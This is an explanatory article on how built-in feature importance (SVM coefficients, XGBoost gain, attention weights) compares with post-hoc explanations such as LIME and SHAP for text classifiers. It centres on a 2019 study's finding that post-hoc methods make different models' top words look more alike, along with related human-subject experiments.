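# Do post-hoc explanations smooth out the built-in importance signals of neural models?

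## Two ways to say which words mattered, and how to compare them

Feature importance is a score for each part of a machine-learning model's input, meant to show how much that part mattered to one prediction. For a model that classifies text, the parts are usually words. The scores appear as a list of top words or as a heat map, a copy of the text with the high-scoring words shaded. Developers use them to look for faults in a model, and people who only act on the model's output may have no other way to see how it works.

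Built-in importance scores for words come from a part of the model itself, such as the coefficients of a linear model, while post-hoc scores come from a separate procedure run on the finished model. In *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) applied both to the same text classifiers. They found that different models' top words tended to look more alike under post-hoc methods, which they wrote "smooth" the distance. The meaning of that finding depends on what each kind of score measures and how the lists of top words are compared.

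### Scores that come from the model itself

A linear support vector machine (SVM) has one coefficient for each word in its vocabulary. To classify a text, it multiplies each coefficient by the word's value in that text (in the simplest version, 1 if present and 0 if absent), adds up the products and a constant, and picks a class by the sign of the total. Lai and colleagues used the absolute value of the coefficient as the word's importance, so a strongly negative word ranks as high as a strongly positive one. The coefficient of "fresh" is the same in every restaurant review, so the ranking for one review is the model's overall ranking with the absent words removed.

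XGBoost, which Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, introduced, adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree tests one feature at a time, for instance whether a word occurs, and sends the text left or right until it reaches a leaf that holds a number. During training the algorithm looks for the split that most reduces the loss, its measure of error:

$$\text{gain} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[q(\text{left})+q(\text{right})-q(\text{both})\bigr]-\gamma, \qquad q=\frac{G^2}{\lambda+H}$$

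Here $q$ scores a group of training examples, which can be those that go left, those that go right, or both together. $G$ and $H$ are the sums of the first and second derivatives of the loss over that group, while $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ penalise large leaf values and extra leaves. A word's built-in importance is the average gain over all the splits that use it. Like an SVM coefficient, it is the same for all texts. Because it is an average, a word that the trees use in one split with a large gain can outrank a word that they use in fifty splits with smaller gains.

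The neural networks produce new scores for every text. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes a text word by word and computes at each position an internal vector, the hidden state, which usually carries information from other words too. An attention layer then condenses these vectors into one. Lai and colleagues used the dot-product form that Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, had tested for translation. With $h_s$ for the hidden state at position $s$ and $q$ for a vector to compare it with, the attention weights and the resulting average are

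$$a_s = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_s)}{\sum_{r}\exp(q \cdot h_{r})}, \qquad c = \sum_s a_s h_s.$$

The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If a word occurs several times, its importance in the 2019 study is the average of its weights. Strictly speaking, though, each weight belongs to a hidden state rather than a word.

BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is a transformer, a network that repeatedly recomputes the vector at each position as a mixture of the vectors at all positions. Each layer does this through several attention "heads" that work in parallel with separate weights. The base version has 12 layers of 12 heads, so getting a single score per word requires choosing among 144 heads or combining them. A special classification token precedes each text, and the classifier uses its final vector. Lai and colleagues took the last-layer weights that this token assigns to the other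 positions, averaged them over the 12 heads, and summed the weights of the pieces when BERT had split a word. They also tried earlier layers and the maximum over heads, and these choices changed the overlap with the SVM's top words.

A coefficient, a drop in training loss and a share of an average are different quantities, so two models could depend on the same words to the same degree and still produce different built-in rankings. Some of the difference between built-in lists may therefore come from how importance is measured rather than from the models.

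### Scores computed afterwards

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which needs nothing but the model's outputs. LIME makes many copies of the text with random words deleted and runs the model $f$ on each copy $z$. It then fits a linear model $g$, whose inputs record only which words are present, by minimising

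$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi(z)=\exp\!\left(-D(z)^2/\sigma^2\right),$$

where $D$ is the distance of the copy from the original and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Lightly edited copies count for more. At most $K$ words may have a nonzero coefficient, and these coefficients are the scores. Lai and colleagues used 1,000 copies per text. Their SVM gave only a label, so they supplied 0.999 or 0.001 in place of a probability, which means that a word can earn a score only if some of the deletions flip the label. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) proved that, with enough copies, LIME gives meaningful scores for linear models and simple decision trees, and left more complex models to later work. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves warned that a model may bend so sharply around a text that no linear approximation is faithful there.

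SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output when it has only the words in the set $S$. The score of word $i$ in a text with word set $N$, of size $n$, is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

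The bracketed term is the marginal contribution of word $i$, the change in output when it joins the words in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the text's words in which exactly the words in $S$ come before $i$. For example, suppose the text is "not good" and the probability of "positive" is 0.5 with no words, 0.9 with "good" alone, 0.4 with "not" alone and 0.1 with both. "Good" adds 0.4 if it comes first and subtracts 0.3 if it follows "not", so its score is the average, 0.05. By the same calculation, "not" scores −0.45. The two scores sum to −0.40, the change in probability from 0.5 with no words to 0.1 with both.

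Lundberg and Lee showed that no other additive scores account exactly for the prediction in this way, give zero to absent features and never fall when a feature's contribution rises. Computing the scores exactly is slow, since a 20-word sentence has over a million subsets. Their Kernel SHAP instead estimates them with a regression like LIME's but with different weights on the copies. For a linear model with independent features, the formula simplifies to $w_i(x_i-E[x_i])$, the coefficient times the difference between the word's value and its average value. A word that occurs in 90% of reviews therefore scores only a tenth of its coefficient when it is present. Lai and colleagues used this linear formula for the SVM, a tree-specific method for XGBoost and a gradient-based one for the neural networks, so "SHAP" in their results covers three procedures, all of which use the model's internals.

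Gradient methods start from the derivative of the output with respect to each input, the closest thing a network has to a coefficient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, showed how this can fail. Their one-input network rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, although $x$ is the sole reason that the output is 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$, which for text can be an all-zero word vector:

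$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, half of the path has slope 1 and half has slope 0, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, as it should be. The scores always sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough.

Although these methods are derived differently, *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes LIME, Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients and five others as simple approximations of the model around one input, which differ in how they define the neighbourhood of that input and how they penalise errors.

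### When are two lists alike?

The 2019 study used top-k Jaccard similarity, which compares two lists of the $k$ highest-scoring words by dividing the number of words in both lists by the number in either. If the lists share $s$ words, the similarity is $s/(2k-s)$. For one Yelp review of a burrito restaurant, Lai and colleagues print the top ten words for each model. By built-in importance, the SVM and the LSTM share five words ("prepared", "always", "fresh", "quick" and "favorite"), so their similarity is 5/15, or 0.33. The SVM and BERT share only "quick", which gives 1/19, or 0.05.

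They chose this measure partly because people see only the top words, and partly because methods like LIME give most words a score of zero. Interviews in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) support the first reason. The 25 data scientists interviewed typically looked at the top 5 to 10 features, and 24 of them thought that raw scores from different methods are not directly comparable. Krishna and colleagues divide the number of shared words by $k$ instead, which changes the SVM–LSTM figure from 0.33 to 0.5, so results from the two measures can't be compared directly.

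Some overlap arises by chance. If two procedures each pick 5 words at random from a sentence of 20 different words, they share 1.25 on average. The chances of sharing none, one, two or three are about 19%, 44%, 29% and 7%, and the expected Jaccard similarity is about 0.15. Two random top-10 lists from 100 different words share one word on average, and their expected similarity is about 0.055. A similarity of 0.15 is therefore what chance alone would produce on average in the short sentence, but nearly three times the chance level in a long review. The burrito review has a little over fifty different words, so two random top-10 lists would share about two of them, which is more than the SVM and BERT share.

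Rank correlations use the whole text. For Kendall's tau, take every pair of words and check whether both rankings put them in the same order:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Kendall's tau runs from −1 to 1, averages 0 for random rankings, and reaches 0.9 when 95% of pairs are in the same order. LIME's zeros make tied scores common, and *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) gives the correction to the denominator that ties require. Spearman's rho is the ordinary linear correlation (Pearson's $r$) between the two sets of ranks. A few large changes in rank lower rho more than they lower tau.

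*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) constructed an example in which these measures disagree. Two methods score the words in "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Both score "great" far above the rest, at 1.00 and 0.80, and give no other word more than 0.06, but they rank the other six words in opposite orders. The six pairs that include "great" match and the remaining fifteen do not, so tau is (6 − 15)/21 = −0.43. Rho is −0.25. The top-1 Jaccard similarity is 1, but at $k=3$ it drops to 0.2 because unimportant words fill two of the three places. The order of the unimportant words has no effect on Jaccard similarity only while $k$ is no larger than the number of important words. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) found that measured agreement depends on $k$ and proposed setting $k$ separately for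 each text.

The opposite can also happen. If the top five words in a ranking of 100 swap places with the next five, only 25 of the 4,950 pairs change order, so tau is 0.99, but the top-5 Jaccard similarity is 0.

Jukić and colleagues prefer Pearson's $r$ on the raw scores, which is 0.99 for the Rashomon sentence. The choice of measure also matters on real data. For an LSTM trained on film reviews, they measured the agreement between integrated gradients and a gradient-based form of SHAP at 0.68 by tau and 0.94 by Pearson's $r$. But when one word scores far higher than the rest, Pearson's $r$ mostly measures whether both methods found that word. Another compromise, rank-biased overlap, gives more weight to the top of the list, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) reports it alongside tau and rho. No measure has become standard, and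 a low tau in one study does not contradict a high Jaccard similarity in another.

### Three meanings of "smooth"

The claim that post-hoc methods smooth importance can mean at least three things.

- **Models look more alike.** Apply one method to two models and compare the lists. This is cross-model similarity. On the burrito review the SVM and BERT share one word out of ten by built-in importance and three by LIME.
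- **Methods look more alike.** Apply two methods, say LIME and SHAP, to one model. This is cross-method similarity.
- **One heat map looks more even.** Apply one method to one model and ask whether the scores spread over many words or pile up on a few.

Lai and colleagues meant similarity between models. When they held the model fixed and varied the method, they did not find that LIME and SHAP lists were reliably closer to each other than to the built-in ones. They also report an entropy, which measures how varied the important words are across a whole dataset, not how evenly importance is spread.

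Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for another. LIME could pick the same five words for an SVM and an LSTM while SHAP picks a different five for both, in which case the models would look alike even though the methods disagreed. Switching from attention to LIME can also make two models' word lists more similar while making each heat map less even, because attention gives every position a weight above zero and LIME gives exactly zero to all but $K$ words.

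### Similarity is not faithfulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's prediction depends on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers rely on stand-ins that may capture different aspects of it, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. In erasure, a common stand-in, researchers delete the words that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes.

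Similarity involves no such check. A method that ignored the model and always returned the five longest words in the text would have a perfect cross-model similarity of 1, but its explanations would be worthless. Conversely, if two models rely on different words, accurate explanations of them should differ. So when LIME makes the explanations of an SVM and an LSTM more similar, the similarity score doesn't show whether LIME removed a difference that came only from comparing coefficients with attention weights or hid a real difference between the models.

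Researchers sometimes treat similarity between explanations as a sign of faithfulness. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, describes a test that compares a method's explanations of a model with those of a smaller copy trained to imitate it, and counts agreement in the method's favour. The test assumes that models with the same predictions reason in the same way, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found underlying much of the literature. Sundararajan and colleagues propose a related requirement, implementation invariance, under which two networks that compute the same function must receive identical scores. Neither idea determines how similar the explanations should be for two classifiers that give different answers on some texts.

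Agreement between methods on one model is no safer as a test, because two methods can differ when each correctly follows its own definition of credit. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the output is the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it alone sets the minimum. The Shapley formula gives each input half, because neither can raise the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these answers somewhat subjective. Their example counts against the claim by Jukić and colleagues, who argue that a trained model can have only one true importance ranking for a decision, so if two methods differ, at least one is unfaithful. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, doubt that any one method can serve as the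 standard for judging the rest.

Built-in importance can't fill that role by default either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests as any post-hoc method. Their example is attention, which many researchers trusted until experiments in 2019 cast doubt on it. If attention weights don't reflect what an LSTM depends on, a post-hoc method that makes the LSTM's top words more like an SVM's may be correcting an error rather than smoothing out a real difference.

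## The 2019 comparison of SVM, XGBoost, LSTM and BERT

Most earlier research judged an explanation method by how well it reflected a model's internal workings. Lai and colleagues instead studied the lists of top words that the methods produce. They trained five classifiers on each of three tasks and ranked the words in each test text by built-in importance, LIME and SHAP. They then measured the Jaccard similarity between lists for the same text and averaged it over the texts, first comparing different models under the same method, then different methods on the same model.

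### Three tasks and five classifiers

In the first task, the models learned to tell positive Yelp reviews (four or five stars) from negative ones (one or two stars), using a sample of 12,000 reviews. The second task was the same but used single sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). The third was to spot fake hotel reviews. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the fake ones. Yelp reviews average 135 words, SST sentences 20 and hotel reviews 164, counting punctuation marks as words. The lists therefore went up to ten words for the reviews but only to five for SST, where five words are a quarter of the average sentence.

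The 2019 paper gives the size of the hotel dataset as 1,200 reviews, but *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) lists 800 genuine and 800 deceptive ones. The total of 1,600 is probably right. A fifth of each dataset served as the test set, which would be 320 reviews out of 1,600 or 240 out of 1,200. All five accuracies on this task correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 320, but four of them are impossible with a test set of 240.

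| Accuracy on the test set (%) | BERT | LSTM with attention | SVM (ℓ2) | SVM (ℓ1) | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 95.5 | 93.9 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 88.8 |
| SST | 92.2 | 82.6 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 75.9 |
| Hotel reviews | 90.9 | 88.4 | 86.3 | 84.4 | 83.4 |

The ℓ2 SVM is trained with a penalty on the squares of its coefficients, which makes them small but rarely zero, while the ℓ1 SVM's penalty is on their absolute values, which sets many to exactly zero. "SVM" without a label means the ℓ2 version from here on. BERT was the most accurate model on every task and XGBoost the least, with a gap of 16 points on SST. Models whose answers differ this often probably depend on somewhat different words, so a faithful method shouldn't give them identical word lists.

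### One restaurant review by hand

The burrito review from the previous section illustrates the comparison. Its writer likes the place, finds the ingredients "always fresh", and warns about the hot sauce and limited seating. Lai and colleagues list the review's top ten words for four of the models, by built-in importance and by LIME. Counting the shared words gives the two middle columns below. The last column gives their average count over the Yelp test reviews, which they report as exact numbers only for built-in importance.

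| Pair of models | Built-in, this review: words shared (Jaccard) | LIME, this review: words shared (Jaccard) | Built-in, Yelp average (Jaccard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM and XGBoost | 6 (0.43) | 7 (0.54) | 0.38 |
| SVM and LSTM | 5 (0.33) | 6 (0.43) | 0.26 |
| SVM and BERT | 1 (0.05) | 3 (0.18) | 0.18 |
| XGBoost and LSTM | 4 (0.25) | 5 (0.33) | 0.19 |
| XGBoost and BERT | 1 (0.05) | 4 (0.25) | 0.14 |
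| LSTM and BERT | 5 (0.33) | 4 (0.25) | 0.21 |

Under LIME, the overlap is higher for five of the six pairs. By built-in importance, "quick" is the only word on all four lists. Under LIME, "fresh", "favorite" and "and" are on all four, and they are the only words the SVM and BERT share. A match on "and" raises Jaccard similarity as much as a match on "favorite". Two random lists of ten words from this review would also share three or more about a quarter of the time. The rise from 0.05 to 0.18 for the SVM and BERT therefore illustrates the finding but is weak evidence for it.

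For the LSTM and BERT, the overlap falls instead, from five shared words in the built-in lists ("me", "relatively", "enough", "ingredients" and "quick") to four in the LIME lists. Both built-in lists come from attention weights, which may be part of the reason they looked alike. LIME would remove that advantage over other pairs, since it scores all four models in the same way.

The results are quite different when the model stays the same and the method changes. XGBoost's built-in and LIME lists share nine of ten words (0.82). The SVM's two lists share five (0.33), as do the LSTM's. BERT's share only "enough" (0.05). BERT's attention list has five words in common with LIME's list for the LSTM, but only one with LIME's list for BERT. So on this review, LIME makes BERT's list more similar to the SVM's by replacing nine of its ten words. We can't tell from the overlap whether that is an improvement.

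XGBoost's high figure may arise because both lists of important words come from the limited set that its trees split on. A word outside that set has no built-in importance, and deleting it cannot change the output, so LIME should also give it a score near zero. The SVM's low figure is more surprising, because LIME fits a linear model and the SVM is already linear.

### Different models under the same method

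Across the Yelp test set, the two SVMs had the most similar built-in lists, as Lai and colleagues had predicted. Their average Jaccard similarity was 0.76, or between eight and nine shared words out of ten. The SVM and XGBoost scored 0.38, or between five and six words. Every pair that included a neural network scored lower, down to 0.14 for XGBoost and BERT. All these averages are well above the 0.055 that random lists would score on a review with 100 different words.

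On all three tasks, the SVM's accuracy is closer to the LSTM's than to XGBoost's, yet its top words are more like XGBoost's, so accuracy doesn't explain this order. A more likely reason is that the SVM and XGBoost both work on separate words and have one fixed importance per vocabulary word, whereas the networks compute new attention weights for every text.

For the other tasks and for shorter lists, the results are curves without printed values, so only their order is certain. The SVM's and XGBoost's built-in importance lists were more similar to each other than either was to the LSTM's at every list length on all three tasks, usually by a wide margin. On SST, the top one or two words of XGBoost and the LSTM overlapped less than random picks would. Noise in the rankings would only lower the overlap to chance level, so this suggests that XGBoost's gain and the LSTM's attention favour different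 kinds of words. BERT's lists gave similar results.

The post-hoc methods reduced these differences. LIME gave higher similarity between the SVM and the LSTM than built-in importance did, at every list length on every task. SHAP also tended to raise the similarity, but less consistently. *Supplementary Material for Many Faces of Feature Importance*, by Lai, Cai and Tan, reports similar results for the ℓ1 SVM and BERT, and contains the phrase about methods that "smooth" the distance. The smoothing was only partial, since the SVM and XGBoost still shared more top words with each other than with the neural networks under LIME and SHAP, as they did under built-in importance.

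The evidence for smoothing comes from comparisons between a neural network and a traditional model. Lai and colleagues don't plot a LIME or SHAP curve for the LSTM paired with BERT, the pair whose overlap fell in the burrito review, so their results don't show whether post-hoc methods also increase the overlap between two neural networks.

Before running the experiment, the researchers had reason to expect smoothing, because LIME and SHAP both describe any model's prediction as a sum of word scores, while built-in scores come from very different mechanisms. The same reasoning implied that LIME's list for a given model should look more like SHAP's list than like the built-in one, but it did not. Afterwards they offered another explanation for the LIME effect, which is that LIME uses only the model's predictions and not its internals. This fits with the weaker effect of SHAP, since their SHAP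 procedures did use the models' internals. They called this explanation likely but did not test it.

### Different methods on the same model

For a given model, no two methods were consistently the most similar. The order of the three pairs (built-in with LIME, built-in with SHAP, and LIME with SHAP) depended on both the task and the model. On SST, built-in and LIME could be the most similar pair, the second most similar or the least similar, depending on the model. The curves for the hotel reviews were even more intertwined.

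The paper's results suggest that an SVM and an LSTM will usually agree more about the important words under LIME than under built-in importance. But there is no particular reason to expect LIME and SHAP to produce matching lists for the same LSTM.

The methods disagreed most on the neural networks. In the main comparison, similarity between methods was generally lowest for the LSTM, especially between LIME and SHAP. Attention may have differed from these two post-hoc methods because each attention weight belongs to a hidden state that mixes several words, but that can't explain why LIME and SHAP differed from each other. Almost all pairs of methods still overlapped more than random lists would, mostly by a sizeable margin. The exception was SHAP on BERT, where the overlap was close to chance. BERT's results in general were much nearer to chance on the hotel reviews than on the other tasks.

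The near-chance result may reflect how Lai and colleagues computed the SHAP scores. SHAP's gradient-based procedure needs a network whose output changes smoothly with its input, but BERT's input is a series of whole numbers that stand for pieces of words. They worked around this by treating the step that looks up each piece's vector as a matrix multiplication. They don't report checking whether the resulting scores tracked BERT's predictions. Either a faulty approximation or a real disagreement about what matters could produce the same overlap score.

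*Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* found that explanation methods can differ even on simple models where one would expect them to agree. The SVM in the burrito review is a small example of this, with only five words shared between its coefficients and its LIME scores.

### Longer lists, longer texts and agreement on the answer

In SST the similarity between lists mostly rose as the lists grew longer, in Yelp it rose or stayed level, and on the hotel reviews it varied. Lai and colleagues had expected the shortest lists to be the most similar, because they assumed that all models and methods would at least agree on the one or two most important words. Part of the rise in SST is due to chance. In a sentence of 20 different words, two random one-word lists have an expected similarity of 0.05, and two random five-word lists about 0.15. Even allowing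 for this, the lists showed no extra agreement on the top words, which matters because those are the words people look at.

They also expected two models to share more important words on texts where they predict the same label. On SST this generally held for the SVM and the LSTM. On Yelp it failed for LIME, and on the hotel reviews it failed for all three methods, with the overlap sometimes higher where the models disagreed. They concluded that models can have different reasons for their predictions whether they agree or disagree.

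This may still be compatible with the idea that LIME makes models look alike because it uses only their predictions, though that idea might suggest that LIME's lists should be most alike where the predictions match. The lists rank words by absolute score, so a word can be at the top of both even if it pushes the two models' predictions in opposite directions. Labels are also a coarse summary of predictions. For example, probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 give different labels, while 0.51 and 0.99 give the same one.

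This comparison also uses uneven numbers of texts. When there are only two possible answers, two classifiers disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. If the hotel test set had 320 reviews, the SVM got 44 wrong and the LSTM 37, so they disagreed on between 7 and 81 reviews. An average over so few reviews is much less certain than one over the 239 or more on which they agreed.

As predicted, the lists overlapped less in longer texts, and this relationship was stronger for longer lists, with some exceptions for LIME and SHAP. Chance alone would again produce much of this pattern. Two random lists of ten words share an average of two words in a text of 50 different words, but only 0.5 in a text of 200. To show that models or methods diverge more on long texts, one would have to subtract the overlap expected by chance at each length.

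Texts with a more varied vocabulary showed more agreement, although Lai and colleagues had expected less. They measured variety with the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Long texts repeat words more often, so this ratio falls as length rises. The rank correlation between the two was −0.92 on Yelp, −0.59 on SST and −0.84 on the hotel reviews. They concluded that the ratio had mostly measured length again rather than complexity.

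### What kinds of words the methods choose

The paper also describes the important words across a whole dataset. Lai and colleagues predicted that deep models would produce more varied important words, and they measured this with entropy,

$$H=-\sum_w p_w \log_2 p_w,$$

where $p_w$ can be read as the share of all top-$k$ places in the dataset that word $w$ fills. If the same word were at the top of every text, the entropy for $k=1$ would be 0. If eight words each took the top place equally often, it would be 3. The LSTM usually had the highest entropy and XGBoost the lowest, and BERT was also high. Lai and colleagues suggest that this variety contributes to the low similarity between the LSTM and the other models. They add that it can't be the only cause, because the order of the SVM and XGBoost was less stable.

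This entropy measures how much the lists of top words differ between texts, so it can't show whether attention is diffuse within a text. It is well above zero even at $k=1$, where each text's list has just one word and there is no spread within it to measure. A network could put 99% of its attention on one word in each text, a different one every time, and get a high entropy without being diffuse. Another network could spread its attention almost evenly but always give slightly more to the full stop, and its entropy at $k=1$ would be zero. Attention so diffuse that the choice of the top ten words is almost arbitrary could explain why attention lists match no others, but testing this would require the weights within each text, which the paper doesn't analyse.

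The results for parts of speech were mixed. As expected, adjectives were more important for sentiment than for detecting fake reviews. Pronouns did not always play an important role, although earlier research had identified them as a clue to deception. The LSTM's attention strongly emphasized nouns in the hotel reviews. For every model's built-in importance, determiners such as "the" made up a smaller share of the important words than of the texts as a whole.

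Post-hoc methods generally brought the mix of word types in the lists closer to the mix in the texts, with some exceptions for the LSTM and BERT. Lai and colleagues connect this to the smoothing result, since lists that all resemble the texts should also resemble one another. But a noisier method would produce the same shift, because words picked at random would match the mix in the texts almost perfectly. In the burrito review, LIME's list for the SVM includes "the", "be", "and" and "you", none of which has one of the SVM's ten largest coefficients. Noise can't be the whole explanation, though, because unrelated random errors would have lowered the overlap between models, and LIME raised it.

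### Limits of the comparison

Lai and colleagues report results for one trained copy of each model, and the error bars in their plots show standard errors for averages over texts. A neural network's weights depend on random choices during training, so a second LSTM trained on the same data could have a somewhat different list of top words. The score of 0.26 between the SVM and the LSTM is hard to interpret without knowing how much two LSTMs would differ. If two LSTMs scored 0.9 with each other, most of the gap would come from the type of model, but if they scored only 0.4, much of it could come from the training run. The 0.76 between the two SVMs can't be used to estimate this variation, since training a linear SVM is far less sensitive to random choices. LIME also adds randomness through its 1,000 altered copies of each text, and the paper doesn't compare repeated LIME runs either.

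The SVM's artificial probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 are another problem. If deleting "favorite" lowers the SVM's total from 2.0 to 0.5, the text is still classified as positive and LIME receives 0.999 both times, so that copy doesn't reveal the word's effect. This probably made the SVM's LIME scores noisier, and may be why they matched its coefficients so poorly in the burrito review. Such noise would usually lower the SVM's overlap with other models, so LIME's true effect on those pairs may be larger than reported.

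It isn't clear which attention weights produced the BERT results. The paper describes weights from the first token, the classification token, in the final layer. The same description appears in one version of the appendix and in *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, and both give the model 12 layers. The supplement on the conference's site instead describes a BERT with 8 layers and takes the weights from the last token, a separator that marks the end of the text. It also says that this last token feeds the classifier, although in BERT's standard design the classification token does that.

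The discrepancy is probably more than a wording error. In the 8-layer version, attention in the final layer was more similar to the SVM's coefficients than attention in any other layer, while in the 12-layer version the final layer was not always the most similar. So Lai and colleagues seem to have computed at least some BERT results twice. Yet the Yelp averages for BERT's built-in importance are the same in the conference paper and in Lai's thesis, so we can't tell which set-up they come from. If they come from the separator, they are based on a token that a standard BERT classifier doesn't use for its prediction, and BERT's low built-in similarity would be partly an artefact. The full stop at the top of BERT's list for the burrito review at least shows that punctuation could displace words. The comparison between the SVM and the LSTM doesn't depend on any of this and remains the firmer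 evidence for smoothing.

### Do the highlights help people?

Overlap scores don't measure whether LIME's words help people more than attention's do. The 2019 paper left the effect on people to later work. In one relevant experiment the following year, Lai, Liu and Tan showed people hotel reviews with ten words highlighted and asked them to decide whether each review was genuine or deceptive. The highlights came from the coefficients of a linear SVM, BERT's attention weights or LIME applied to BERT. Half of the participants first worked through a tutorial of ten example reviews, each shown with the correct answer, the model's prediction and the highlights. Nobody saw the model's predictions during the test.

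The three kinds of highlights, each with and without the tutorial, made six groups. The researchers recruited 480 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, randomly assigned 80 to each group, and gave each person 20 reviews from the test set. They had registered their hypotheses in advance. Lai's thesis reports the average accuracy of each group. Since half the reviews in the dataset are genuine and half are deceptive, random guessing would average 50%.

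| Source of the highlights | Colours | Accuracy without tutorial (%) | Accuracy with tutorial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM coefficients | red and green | 64.1 | 72.8 |
| BERT, LIME | red and green | 59.2 | 64.9 |
| BERT, attention | blue | 54.1 | 58.2 |

People did better with LIME highlights than with attention highlights, by 5.1 percentage points without the tutorial and 6.7 with it. All differences between the three sources were statistically significant. Attention highlights seem not to have helped people without a tutorial, since people with neither highlights nor a tutorial scored 54.6% in a separate experiment by the same group.

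The result doesn't show that LIME's words were better, though, because the two kinds of highlights also differed in colour. LIME scores can be positive or negative, so words that pointed to a genuine review were green and words that pointed to a deceptive one were red. Attention weights are never negative, so those highlights were darker or lighter shades of blue, which showed readers how much a word mattered but not which answer it supported.

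Another experiment in the same series shows how much the colours matter. All its participants had taken a tutorial, and any highlights they saw marked the words with the largest SVM coefficients. Participants scored 57.8% with blue highlights and 70.7% with red and green ones. The 12.9-point difference is about twice the advantage of LIME over attention, so the colours alone could account for that advantage. The 57.8% for blue SVM highlights is almost the same as the 58.2% for blue attention highlights after a tutorial. This comparison is rough, because the experiments were separate and the tutorials differed, but it gives no sign that the words highlighted by attention were worse than those highlighted by SVM coefficients. A fair test of LIME against attention would show LIME's words in blue as well.

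Red and green highlights may also help by revealing the model's prediction, which has little to do with explaining it. When most of the highlighted words are red, the model has probably classified the review as deceptive, so a person who goes with the majority colour will often copy the answer of a model that is right at least 86% of the time. When the researchers added the SVM's predicted label to red and green highlights, participants' accuracy rose only from 70.7% to 72.3%, which was not significant. A small change would be expected if the colours had already largely revealed the label.

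The SVM's highlights helped people more than LIME's highlights for BERT, although both used red and green and BERT is the more accurate model. Lai and colleagues had predicted this, partly because of the entropy result from 2019. An SVM's important words recur from one review to the next, so people are more likely to learn them. For example, people who invent a hotel stay tend to name the city rather than particular places in it, and the SVM associates "Chicago" with deception. But people can learn such a pattern without understanding it. In a smaller study with 16 engineering students, all 12 who saw example reviews were confused about why the highlighted words counted as genuine or deceptive.

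The group didn't test LIME highlights for the SVM. The SVM's coefficients and BERT's LIME scores differ in both model and explanation method, so either could explain the advantage of 4.9 points without a tutorial and 7.9 with one.

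## Why methods that see only outputs can bring models closer

Lai and colleagues suspected that LIME makes models look alike because it uses only their predictions. Working through a few small models by hand shows when this must be true and when it isn't.

### Opposite attention, identical outputs

Suppose two models read a two-word text. Each model multiplies each word's attention weight by its value and adds up the products. Masking a word sets its product to zero and doesn't change the other word's attention weight.

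| | Model A, first word | Model A, second word | Model B, first word | Model B, second word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Value | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Product | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Both models output 1.4 for the full text, 0.8 for the first word alone, 0.6 for the second word alone and 0 for neither. Attention ranks the first word higher in model A and the second higher in model B, so the top-1 Jaccard similarity is 0. SHAP and LIME use only the four outputs, which are the same for both models, so they must give both models the same scores. SHAP gives the first word 0.8 and the second 0.6, as does LIME if its regression has no penalty. The similarity rises to 1, but no real difference between the models is lost, because model B's larger value for the first word makes up for that word's smaller attention weight.

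This depends on how the masking works. In a real attention layer, the weights of the remaining words must add up to 1, so a word left alone gets a weight of 1. Model A then outputs 1 for the first word alone and 3 for the second, while model B outputs 4 and 0.75. If the empty text gives 0, the Shapley values are −0.3 and 1.7 for model A, and 2.325 and −0.925 for model B. The models again have different top words, and each model's top word is the one with less attention. Smoothing is therefore no longer automatic with this kind of masking, which is closer to what happened to the LSTM in the 2019 study because LIME deletes words.

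### Implementation invariance

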